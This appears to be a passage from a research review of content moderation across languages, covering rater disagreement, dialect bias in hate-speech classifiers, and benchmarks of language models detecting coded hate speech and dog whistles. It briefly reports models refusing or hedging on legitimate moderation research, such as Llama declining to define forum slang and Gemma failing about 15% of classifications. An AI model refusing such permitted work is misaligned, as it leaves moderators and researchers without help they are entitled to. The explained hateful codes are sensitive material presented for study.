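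In the survey, 41% of respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The figure was 58% among Tamil speakers, about 42% among Quechua speakers, 41% among Maghrebi Arabic speakers and 22% among Kiswahili speakers. Local partner organisations, including digital rights groups, distributed the survey and probably reached many people who already cared about censorship, so the figures can't be generalised to all speakers. They are also weak evidence for ranking the languages, because a different partner recruited the respondents in each region.

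Nobody checked the removed posts against the rules. Users know what happened to them but often have to guess why. Tamil users, for example, said that platforms ignored caste-based abuse because American rules didn't mention caste. Meta's public rules do list caste as a protected characteristic, so on Facebook the problem may be enforcement.

### Three ways to set the rules

Elswah and colleagues found three approaches to policy.

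| Approach | Rules | Moderators | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global (Meta, X, YouTube) | Mostly the same everywhere | Often review posts from other countries | One set to learn, and governments have less room to demand exceptions | Misses local meanings and local forms of abuse |
| Local (TikTok and some others) | Some vary by country or region | Often review posts from other countries | Takes account of local customs | Can silence people who challenge those customs |
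| Multi-country (JamiiForums) | Follow each country's laws and norms | Review posts from their own country | Reviewers know the dialect and the background | Expensive to expand, and exposed to national governments |

TikTok moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but leave it up if it came from Tunisia. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians could not. Several moderators admitted forgetting which interpretation applied where. The greater danger is to the people a custom restricts. A woman in the Gulf who films herself to protest against dress codes would lose her video. A platform that followed the Iranian government's standards would presumably have banned the cartoon of Khamenei.

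JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site with about three million users, relies mainly on human moderators and assigns them to content from their own country. Its users seemed satisfied, but this is weak evidence that the method would work for a platform with billions of users and hundreds of languages. Following national law also gives a government a lot of influence. In September 2025, Tanzania's communications regulator suspended the site's licence for 90 days over material it said defamed the president.

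The three approaches combine the choice of whether rules vary by country with the separate choice of whether moderators know the place a post comes from. A company could keep a common rule against incitement and still have people from the Rift Valley judge whether *madoadoa* refers to an ethnic group or a leopard's spots. None of the platforms compared worked this way, but it looks like the better option for coded speech, because reviewers need local knowledge to decode a threat but not a local standard for what counts as one. It doesn't help with dress or drugs, where people disagree about the standard itself. Developers of AI models face a similar choice about whose norms a refusal should follow.

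### Why more data would not be enough

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who mostly worked on the same four languages. Many of the experts thought that a shortage of data, which engineers often blame for poor moderation in these languages, doesn't fully explain it. Elswah co-wrote both studies, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

Company policy causes some of the data shortage. A professor in Tanzania wanted to study how hateful vocabulary had changed between Kenya's elections of 2007 and 2022, but could get neither the old posts nor the new ones. Others complained that TikTok offered data access only to researchers in the US and Europe. Companies also filled gaps with poor substitutes, such as old Bible translations for Quechua.

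Another problem is who labels the data. In India, "shuttlecock" is a derogatory term for Muslim women who wear the burqa. A researcher working on Tamil said that his team caught such codes because it included feminist activists and survivors of harassment. Those survivors also recognised "you are my sweetheart" as part of a pattern of harassment, whereas the mostly male gig workers whom companies hire would probably mark it as harmless. More labels from the same workers would only make a classifier more confident in their reading. But many people use "sweetheart" kindly, so a classifier trained only on the survivors' labels might flag many harmless messages.

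Software can also damage a word before a classifier sees it. Many programs split text into common sequences of letters, which works well for English. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") consists of *rima-* ("speak"), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis), and a program that splits it in the wrong places loses those meanings. Other programs reduce words to their roots. One turned a Tamil word for nipples, which is common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", and the classifier ignored it.

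These technical complaints mostly concern older classifiers. The large language models that platforms are now adopting still split words into pieces but don't normally reduce them to roots, so the Tamil example may matter less now. The complaints about access and labels still apply. The interviews can't show how much each obstacle contributes, and only three of the experts specialised in Quechua. Several of the experts ran start-ups or depended on scarce research funding, which gave them an interest in the outcome.

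### When raters disagree

Cultural differences remain even when everyone reads the same language. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a collection of 1,580 English posts. Five raters from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the US) marked each post as hate or not, and the majority vote became that country's label.

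The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. For any two countries, the labels matched on an average of 78.8% of posts, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

The 56.2% figure makes national differences look larger than they are. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two panels of five raters at random, ignoring nationality, the panels agreed on only about 81% of posts. National differences therefore lowered the average by about two percentage points and the figure for Singapore and South Africa by seven. Much of the remaining disagreement was between individuals. The researchers had also deliberately collected posts that were likely to be hateful, and people would agree far more often about an ordinary feed. The Singaporeans were recruited through a different website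 from the other raters, so some of the difference may reflect who uses that site.

Raters can disagree because some don't know a code or because they have different values. One post in the collection joked that trees in Harlem serve as public transport. The joke compares Black people to apes, but a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood to see this. Most raters in four countries marked the post as hate, but most South African raters didn't. South Africans know the insult well, so these raters probably didn't know about Harlem, and a one-line note would have changed many of their answers.

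Another post complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Australian and British raters marked it as hate, but Singaporean raters didn't. The Singaporeans would have known who Malays were, since Malays are the country's largest minority. They may have considered the post fair comment or been used to the prejudice. An expert on Singapore could describe both possibilities but couldn't settle which standard a platform should apply.

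Lee and colleagues tried to measure why raters disagreed. Two of them read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 38% to subjective matters such as personal bias and swearing. But they inferred these reasons from the posts and didn't ask the raters. A better test would explain the code to the same raters and have them judge the post again. Raters who change their answer probably didn't know the code, while an unchanged answer is more likely to reflect values or a lack of context about the post's author.

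A professor in Tanzania told Shahid and colleagues that bad actors had used the Kenyan phrase *hatupangwingwi* to spread hatred, while Ruto's supporters defended it as a campaign slogan. Both sides knew the phrase, so hiring more Swahili speakers wouldn't have ended the dispute. Expertise also doesn't help when a rule keeps reviewers from using it, as when reviewers fluent in Japanese removed "drop dead".

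### Dialect and beliefs

In African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". In 2019, Perspective API, a widely used tool from a Google sister company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether information about dialect changes people's judgements. Online workers rated 1,351 tweets. Those who saw only the text judged that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody in 42.5% of their answers. This share fell to 33.1% among workers told the dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race.

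This suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the labels. But the workers learned only who was probably speaking, not what the words meant, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the research, warns that the same information can feed raters' prejudices instead.

In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means that about a third of the variation in ratings was associated with these beliefs.

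For posts in African American English, the correlation between ratings and racist beliefs was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white raters didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. This suggests that hiring Black raters may not by itself remove the bias, though the study included only five such posts and none had swear words. In a second study with 571 posts, some of them vulgar, conservative raters did find African American English more offensive. These correlations can't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. Still, in the first study, raters' beliefs were much more closely linked to missing racism than to finding the dialect offensive.

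### How labels get into a classifier

A classifier can repeat raters' mistakes on posts that no rater has seen. The process has four steps:

1. Researchers collect posts. For one widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets, they started from 1,000 terms on a list of hate speech.
2. Several raters label each post, usually without knowing who wrote it, and the majority decides.
3. The classifier estimates the probability of each label from the words. Training adjusts it to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the raters' label.
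4. Developers test the classifier on posts held back from the same collection, with labels from the same raters.

Suppose that 100 training tweets contain "his ass", that the classifier can't otherwise tell them apart, and that raters marked 80 of them as offensive. If it gives each tweet a probability *p* of being offensive, its average penalty is

−0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = 0.8. A platform that removes everything above 0.5 will then remove all 100. Raters objected to 80% of the tweets, but the software removes 100%.

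*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that perfect labels wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If researchers find tweets by searching for slurs, 80 of the 100 might really be abusive. The arithmetic would be the same, so the 20 people who wrote harmless tweets would still lose them.

When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection of 25,000 tweets, it wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% for English associated with white speakers. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. Raters had marked nearly all of the African American English tweets as offensive, so a classifier that almost always predicted "offensive" usually matched their labels. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that the classifier worked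 better for Black users.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the same kind of bias in all of them, so it wasn't limited to one set of raters. Both teams had to assume that tweets in one dialect aren't more abusive on average than tweets in another. Sap and colleagues also relied on software that guesses dialect from vocabulary. When they used self-reported race instead, tweets by Black authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive, which is still a large gap but smaller than the roughly twofold gap for dialect.

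Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that judging messages by their vocabulary instead of what they do causes moderation both to wrongly flag a dialect and to fail to protect its speakers. They acknowledge that the evidence for the two errors comes largely from different groups, with wrongful flagging best documented in English and failure to protect in low-resource languages. Whether or not the errors share a cause, the paper is right to warn that a filter that is less sensitive to African American English will also catch less of the abuse that reaches Black users in that dialect.

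### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with affection or pride. Sabadin and colleagues describe results from HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences, in which four systems cleared only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained plenty of it but few reclaimed slurs.

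The same slur can be friendly from a member of the group it targets and abusive from an outsider, so raters in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) judged each post twice, once as if a member had written it and once as if an outsider had. This makes the labels more informative, but a platform often doesn't know whether the author is a member.

Having members of the targeted group do the labelling is one remedy, but it does not ensure agreement. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) tested this with 21 raters and 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers consider 0.8 high, but no question scored above 0.33. When raters imagined a Black author, their agreement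 on whether to report posts with the n-word was 0.17.

Interviews with seven of the raters suggest that some of the disagreement reflected personal boundaries. One trans person didn't use the anti-gay slur because they felt it belonged to gay men. Group members can also lack the knowledge to understand a post. One rater connected a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" with Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. Some disagreement may just have come from confusing material, since a few posts used the b-word to mean a dog or the British word for a cigarette.

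Each slur had only six to nine raters. Chance and colleagues recruited them through networks for people who work in AI and gave them no training. The study is good evidence that platforms can't assume that members of a community agree with each other, but it doesn't show how divided Black, gay or female users are in general. The raters' judgements were closer to Perspective API's scores when they imagined an outsider as the author. For the n-word, the average gap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.14 with an imagined outsider and 0.42 with an imagined Black author.

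Some researchers have tried to supply the missing context by predicting the identity of a post's author. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and the user's profile whether the author is LGBTQ, then uses the estimate to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. It did about as well as a strong system without that step. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting identity because it supports surveillance. Their objection seems right here, since the estimate brought no clear improvement and a platform that stores such estimates could expose users who have good reason to hide their sexuality.

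Sap and colleagues suggested in 2021 that developers train classifiers on the spread of raters' answers instead of a single majority label. If four of nine raters would report a post, the classifier would be trained to predict 44% instead of "harmless", and the platform could send such posts to a person who can look at the conversation. That should help when the raters lacked context, but if they disagree about whether anyone should use a word at all, the reviewer only adds a tenth opinion and the platform still has to choose a rule.

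## Tests of automated detection of coded language

Once a platform has chosen a rule, it still has to find the posts that break it, and large networks leave most of that work to software. Coded language can set the software three quite different tasks. Since 2020, for example, some American racists have written "jogger" when they mean a Black person, after a white man shot Ahmaud Arbery dead while he was out running. A system may have to:

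- recognise whether "jogger" has that meaning in a particular post or just refers to a runner
- explain the meaning to a moderator who has never come across it
- discover the code before anybody has put it on a list

Researchers have tested language models on all three, with the worst results on discovery.

### Early tests with GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what each one meant. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers to a bare question, and in 54.3% when the researchers defined "dog whistle" and added the word "secretly". Its answers were correct about twice as often for phrases from political speeches as for internet slang. When asked to list dog whistles, it named 45% of those in the glossary, but only 13% of the online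 terms.

They also tested how Perspective API scores toxicity. They took 237 hateful sentences with a blank for the name of a group, and filled the blank with an ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. On average, Perspective rated the sentences as less toxic with the dog whistle than with the ordinary name or the slur, although the rest of each sentence was the same.

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, gave four models 100 short texts, half of which contained a dog whistle. Google's Gemini did best when the prompt included a few worked examples. It correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present in 86.7% of cases, but identified the right words in only 75.5% and defined them correctly in 73.5%. Models often flagged a suspicious text but picked out the wrong provocative phrase. The 62 online workers who tried the same task scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%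 on the same three measures. These workers were members of the public, so the results do not show how models compare with specialists, which a platform would want to know.

Kruk and colleagues got much better results by asking an easier question. They told GPT-4 the word and its coded meaning, then asked which of about ten sentences used it that way. They repeated the question several times and discarded any answer that changed. The precision of the remaining answers reached 96.2%, with somewhat lower recall, and they used this method to collect 16,550 examples of coded use. The method is a sensible way to build a dataset, but moderators also have to decide the doubtful cases it discards.

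### Recognition by newer models

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, which Firoozfar and colleagues tested on their 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. Stronger models have since come out, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so AI can probably now do better than the scores below.

Annotators had found coded wording in 44.8% of the posts. At the document level, a model only had to decide whether a post contained any. At the span level, it had to pick out the coded words, and the researchers accepted an answer that overlapped enough with the annotators' choice. They tried six prompts on each model. One had no taxonomy, four included a list of encoding strategies from earlier research, and the last included their own eleven mechanisms. All six had the same four worked examples.

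| Model | Document macro-F1, no taxonomy | Document macro-F1, weakest earlier taxonomy | Document macro-F1, eleven mechanisms | Span F1, no taxonomy | Span F1, eleven mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.839 | 0.599 | 0.662 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.688 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.599 | 0.645 |

With two of the four earlier taxonomies, all three models had lower document scores than with no taxonomy. Firoozfar and colleagues attribute this to gaps in coverage, since a model may treat the list as complete and overlook anything that doesn't fit it. For example, GPT-5.4 recognised 59% of the posts with codes that follow a rule, such as "161" for Anti-Fascist Action, when it had no taxonomy. It recognised only 32% with a taxonomy that other researchers had drawn from TikTok, and 95% with the eleven mechanisms.

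Coverage can't be the whole explanation, however. The researchers also removed one mechanism at a time from their own list and reran GPT-5.4. Removing the one for switching between languages lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, or about 48 posts, but only ten posts in the collection used that mechanism, so most of the loss must have come from other posts. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to be sensitive to prompt changes in general, and a platform that edits its instructions would be wise to rerun its tests even if the edit looks irrelevant.

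The full taxonomy mainly helped the models find more coded expressions, but it made two of them less precise. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the expressions, up from 48%, but the share of its picks that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend this approach for a first screening and warn against using the results to remove posts automatically. They are clearly right, because the models were looking for any coded wording, harmful or not.

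*Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on a related problem, similarly reported that describing six encoding strategies, such as irony and puns, helped older models detect implicit hate speech in both Chinese and English.

### "Newspaper eat"

Some Chinese-speaking diners have written the English words "newspaper eat" in restaurant reviews on Google Maps. They mean *bu hao chi*, "not tasty". Said quickly, *bu hao* runs together into *bao*, which sounds like the first character of the Chinese word for "newspaper", so *bao chi* becomes "newspaper eat". To understand the complaint, a reader has to translate the words back into Chinese, say them aloud and recognize *bao* as *bu hao*. The restaurant's owner would probably take the phrase for a bad translation.

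Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected such reviews of American businesses. They drew up a list of coded expressions, starting from 23 examples in the news and on social media, and searched about 118,000 Chinese-language reviews for them. They checked the matches by hand, added any new codes to the list and searched again until no new codes appeared. This produced 7,744 labelled reviews, 900 of which contained coded language.

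Many of the codes aren't disguised complaints. The most common one, with 102 uses, replaces the particle *de* with *di* to sound cute. Some reviewers write "fried chicken" (*chaoji*) for "super", which sounds almost the same in Chinese. Coded reviews had lower star ratings on average, but a system that detects coded wording here will also pick up many reviews by satisfied customers.

Wan and colleagues asked five models whether each review contained coded language. The last column of the table gives each model's estimated precision on ordinary reviews, where coded language is much rarer.

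| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated precision on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1% |

The models' instructions included decoded examples from the researchers' taxonomy, such as "fried chicken" for "super", and some of those expressions also occur in the reviews, so the models would probably score lower on unfamiliar codes.

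A model can also detect a code without identifying its type. Only seven reviews used a code like "newspaper eat", which depends on sounds in two languages. When asked for the type of code, GPT-5-mini put all seven in the right class, but it also wrongly put well over a hundred other reviews there.

The researchers also tested how much the codes hindered understanding by asking models to predict a review's star rating from its text. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was 0.52 on ordinary reviews and 0.68 on coded ones, but fell to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with their meanings. This suggests that GPT-5-mini would have understood most of these customers if they had written plainly. DeepSeek-V3.2's error on coded reviews did not improve with decoding (0.80 before and 0.82 after), so something else about those reviews may have confused it.

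### From the test set to real reviews

Before building the full collection, Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews that they hadn't selected for likely codes. Only 19 of them, about one in 284, contained any. In the labelled collection about one in nine does, and this difference greatly affects precision.

To work out how large, one needs to know how often a model flags an uncoded review. Wan and colleagues don't state which reviews they used in the detection test. But the number of reviews they report for each type of code fits all 900 coded ones, so they probably tested the whole collection of 7,744. In that case, the figures for GPT-5-mini are as follows:

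- It caught 0.80 × 900 = 720 coded reviews.
- Since 69% of its flags were correct, it must have flagged 720 / 0.69, or about 1,043 reviews, including 323 uncoded ones.
- The collection contains 6,844 uncoded reviews, so its false-alarm rate was 323 / 6,844, or 4.7%.

Among 10,000 ordinary reviews, about 35 would be coded. GPT-5-mini would detect 28 of them and also flag about 471 uncoded reviews, so its precision would be about 6% (28/499).

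This precision estimate may be too low, because some of the uncoded reviews in the test were unusually hard to classify. About 1,470 of them were collected because they contained a listed expression with its ordinary meaning, or because their English translation contained Chinese words spelt in Latin letters. If half the false alarms came from that group, precision on ordinary reviews would be closer to 9%. But if the researchers tested equal numbers of coded and uncoded reviews, the false-alarm rate would be 36% and the precision below 1%. The natural rate is also uncertain, because it is based on 19 reviews of American restaurants.

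A precision of 6% is far too low for automatic removal, but the model would still save a human reader a lot of work. Someone looking for coded reviews would have to read about 18 flagged reviews to find one, compared with 284 unflagged ones. However, the model would miss one coded review in five.

Firoozfar and colleagues later ran the newer models on 800 of the same reviews, about half of them coded. This time the models did better with any of the taxonomies than with none, although nobody had adapted the taxonomies to Chinese. Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 was 58.3% accurate, little better than if it had called every review uncoded. Judging by its published scores, it caught only about 17% of the coded reviews. With the eleven mechanisms, it caught about 42%, with few false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same mechanisms caught nearly four-fifths, but it also flagged about one in six of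 the uncoded reviews. If coded reviews were as rare as they naturally are, under 2% of the reviews it flagged would be coded.

GPT-5.4 therefore caught a much smaller share of coded reviews than GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different samples and prompts, but the prompts probably explain most of the gap. In their prompts, Wan and colleagues described the tricks Chinese writers use and gave examples in Chinese. A company that buys a newer model and reuses its English instructions could easily end up with a worse detector for its Chinese users.

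*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026), a study of news reports, shows how an artificial test can also make a system look too good. The study asked models whether a text described an antisemitic incident, which is a different task from decoding a post but has the same problem of rare cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised more than 90% of the incidents in two databases that campaign groups maintain, and made no false alarms on nearly 9,000 AI-written reports of harmless events such as a Passover meal or a folk dance class.

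The researchers then tested GPT-4o on 224 real student newspaper articles that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Only 19 described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o found ten of them and wrongly flagged about 27 other articles, for a precision of 27% and a recall of 52.6%. With so few incidents, these figures are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise in the false-alarm rate from zero to about 13%. A report of an angry campus protest may be harder to distinguish from a report of an attack on Jewish students than an article about a folk dance class is. The harmless examples in a test need to resemble the harmless material that the system will process in use.

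### Explaining what extremists mean

If a model flags a post without explaining it, the moderator has to look up the code. In *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"), de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the explanation of coded language. They collected 19.4 million posts from two forums with specialised vocabularies: Stormfront, a white supremacist site, and Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate.

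Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, mistranslated a post on the Incels forum that described a film as being about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER". On the forum, "roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama translated the phrase as average people forming romantic relationships while isolated, intellectual people suffer extreme distress. The translation is fluent and plausible, so a moderator who didn't know the slang would have no reason to doubt it.

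De Kock and colleagues tested whether seven models could recognise in-group language from two forums, Incels and Stormfront. They picked 3,050 candidate words from each forum, using statistics on who wrote each word and when. A doctoral researcher who specialised in these groups then marked which words were in-group language. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront.

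These two scores make Stormfront look harder than it was, because about 46% of the Incels candidates were in-group words, compared with 13% of the Stormfront ones. A program that labeled every candidate an in-group word would score 63% for Incels and 23% for Stormfront, so Llama improved on that baseline by much more on Stormfront. The Incels vocabulary also contains many words built from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

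Fuller instructions that named the forum and its ideology raised F1 scores by about ten points. In general, adding posts that used the word increased recall but lowered precision. Telling the models that the posts came from an extremist forum may have made ordinary words look suspicious. A moderator who sees only posts from a notorious group might well make the same mistake.

Context was much more useful for explaining words. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 to define 300 words from each forum, and experts checked the answers. Given only the word and a definition of in-group language, the model defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly. Given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. Stormfront's vocabulary was harder, and even with ten posts the model defined only 73.5% of the words correctly.

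De Kock and colleagues suggest that this is because Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols. A reader can guess from a few examples that "gymcel" has to do with exercise, but can't work out from any number of examples that KLASP stands for "Klannish loyalty a sacred principle". Llama expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". For such codes, a glossary is likely to help more than extra posts.

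Example posts can also mislead. "Apache" refers to a meme that mocks transgender people, but all ten posts for that word happened to be about real helicopters. In a few cases, Llama refused to define a term because it was hate speech. This happened mainly when the prompt didn't mention the purpose of the research, so a moderator who pastes in an unfamiliar word without explanation may get no answer.

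Only one expert labelled the vocabulary of each forum, and the researchers tested open models from 2024 or earlier. Example posts still helped enough to be worth including, especially since a platform can retrieve ten uses of a word from its own records in moments, although a new code may not have that many yet.

The researchers also trained a smaller model further on the forum posts before fine-tuning it to grade how radical a text was. This raised its macro-F1 by up to 5.2 percentage points. Training on one forum often helped even though the test material came mainly from jihadists and a different part of the far right.

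### Finding codes that nobody has listed

Finding new coded terms is the most important detection task when users change their codes quickly, and models do it badly. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that gives a system a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it. The system then has to find the rest.

The tests used three collections of posts. The first was 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle that GPT-4 had identified. The second was about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third, meant to be realistic, was 7 million tweets, 1 million of which contained a term from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. That share, one in seven, is still much higher than in a normal feed, although many of those tweets presumably use the terms innocently.

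The main score was F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision (P) than to recall (R):

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Sasse and colleagues chose it to spare human reviewers from reading long lists of wrong suggestions. Older methods, which look for words used in similar contexts to the known dog whistles, scored between 1.9 and 5.9 out of 100 at best.

The researchers' own system, EarShot, first converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each post with a known dog whistle, it finds the post with the most similar numbers. One version then uses a language model to list any dog whistles in these matching posts. The other discards posts that a classifier or language model labels as harmless and extracts keywords from the rest.

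| Collection | Best older method, F0.5 | Best EarShot version, F0.5 | EarShot precision | EarShot recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| Gab | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14.8% | 1.7% |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.0% | 1.5% |

On Twitter, EarShot's recall of 1.5% means it found about two of the roughly 140 dog whistles it was supposed to find. The version that did best on Twitter and Gab used a hate-speech classifier to choose which posts to keep. This is close to circular, because people use dog whistles partly to get past such classifiers. On Gab, that version found mostly explicit slurs, while one of the older methods found subtler terms.

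The systems also missed every emoji code and many phrases with common ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve". EarShot did find a few recent anti-trans phrases on Reddit, but newer terms such as "jogger" were harder to find than old ones, so the systems are of limited use to moderators who need to discover new codes.

The choice of score may make the results look worse than they are. When EarShot simply asked Llama 3.1 8B to list dog whistles in the tweets, the model found 60% of the hidden terms, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct, which gave it an F0.5 of 1.2. That precision is far too low for filtering posts, but a discovery tool suggests words, and somebody has to check each word only once. Finding 60% of 140 terms at that precision means about 9,000 suggestions, which a small team could check in a week or two. For a platform with specialists who know the subject, this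 version might be more useful than one with a better score.

The test also counts a newly discovered dog whistle as a mistake unless a researcher examines it separately, because the answer key contains only dog whistles that people have already documented. On the other hand, Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the published glossary during training, which would make the task easier than finding a new code. The language models in EarShot were small even for 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). Larger and newer models may do much better, but a fair test would need codes that came into use after their training ended.

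### When models disagree, and when they share a mistake

In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often gave the same sentence very different ratings, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. One platform may therefore remove a post that another leaves up because the two use different models. The sentences came from templates, so the study is better evidence of disagreement about plain statements than about coded language.

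Codes are common in antisemitic speech. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. The annotators followed the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which many governments have adopted but which critics say can treat criticism of Israel as antisemitism.

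The models also differed in how often they gave a usable answer. Gemma 3 12B failed to give a clear yes or no about 15% of the time, because it refused, hedged or ran on too long. Llama 3.1 8B failed about 4% of the time, and most of the models did better than that. Patel and colleagues reduced the refusals with a prompt that took the model through five steps, including checks for sarcasm and coded language and for whether the author was promoting antisemitism or warning about it. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused in 0.07% of cases.

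The five-step prompt also gave the best F1 scores for antisemitic tweets. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.66 when the researchers asked it about each tweet 30 times and took the majority answer. Two other models scored 0.58. Giving the models more of the written policy didn't reliably help. With simpler prompts, two models got worse when the researchers added the definition's official examples, and most models seemed to do better when the five-step prompt left out the instruction to check the post against the definition.

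When two models disagree about a post, a platform can send it to a person for review, but it gets no such warning when the models make the same mistake. Patel and colleagues therefore also examined 260 tweets on which all eight models agreed with each other but not with the annotators. Offensive language or stereotypes accounted for 28% of these shared errors, quotations and news reports for 25%, and opinions for 21%. The models flagged a tweet in which a typo turned "likes" into an antisemitic slur, and another about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles the same slur. All eight also classified as antisemitic a tweet that sarcastically listed absurd conspiracy theories to mock them.

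Asking a second model would have caught none of these mistakes. Some may have resulted from missing information, because the annotators could look at images, links and replies that the models never received. For several of the tweets that the models wrongly cleared, their explanations included a request for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that it was needed. For posts like these, showing one model the whole conversation would probably help a platform more than showing eight models the same isolated tweet.

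## Tests of how well models understand polite indirectness

Most indirect speech is not meant to hide anything, and a system that searches posts for hidden meanings will find a lot of it. A guest who refuses food may be hungry, and a friend who promises to try to come may have already decided to stay home. Researchers first tested whether language models understand such remarks in English, and have since tested them in Persian, Chinese, Korean and several Indian languages. The best models now do as well as people on some of these tests and clearly worse on others.

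### "I have to work"

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test that used short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he answers, "I have to work." Models were given two versions of each exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and were right if they rated the correct version as more probable. GPT-4 didn't reveal its probabilities, so the researchers checked whether it wrote "yes" or "no". People got 86.2% of the 600 exchanges right on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

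GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, scored 57.7%. Models further trained on varied instructions did much better, with GPT-4 reaching 81.8%. Its score rose to 86.5% with five worked examples and reasoning before each answer. Models repeatedly misinterpreted an exchange in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears, "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus, and GPT-4 usually recognized this when it reasoned first.

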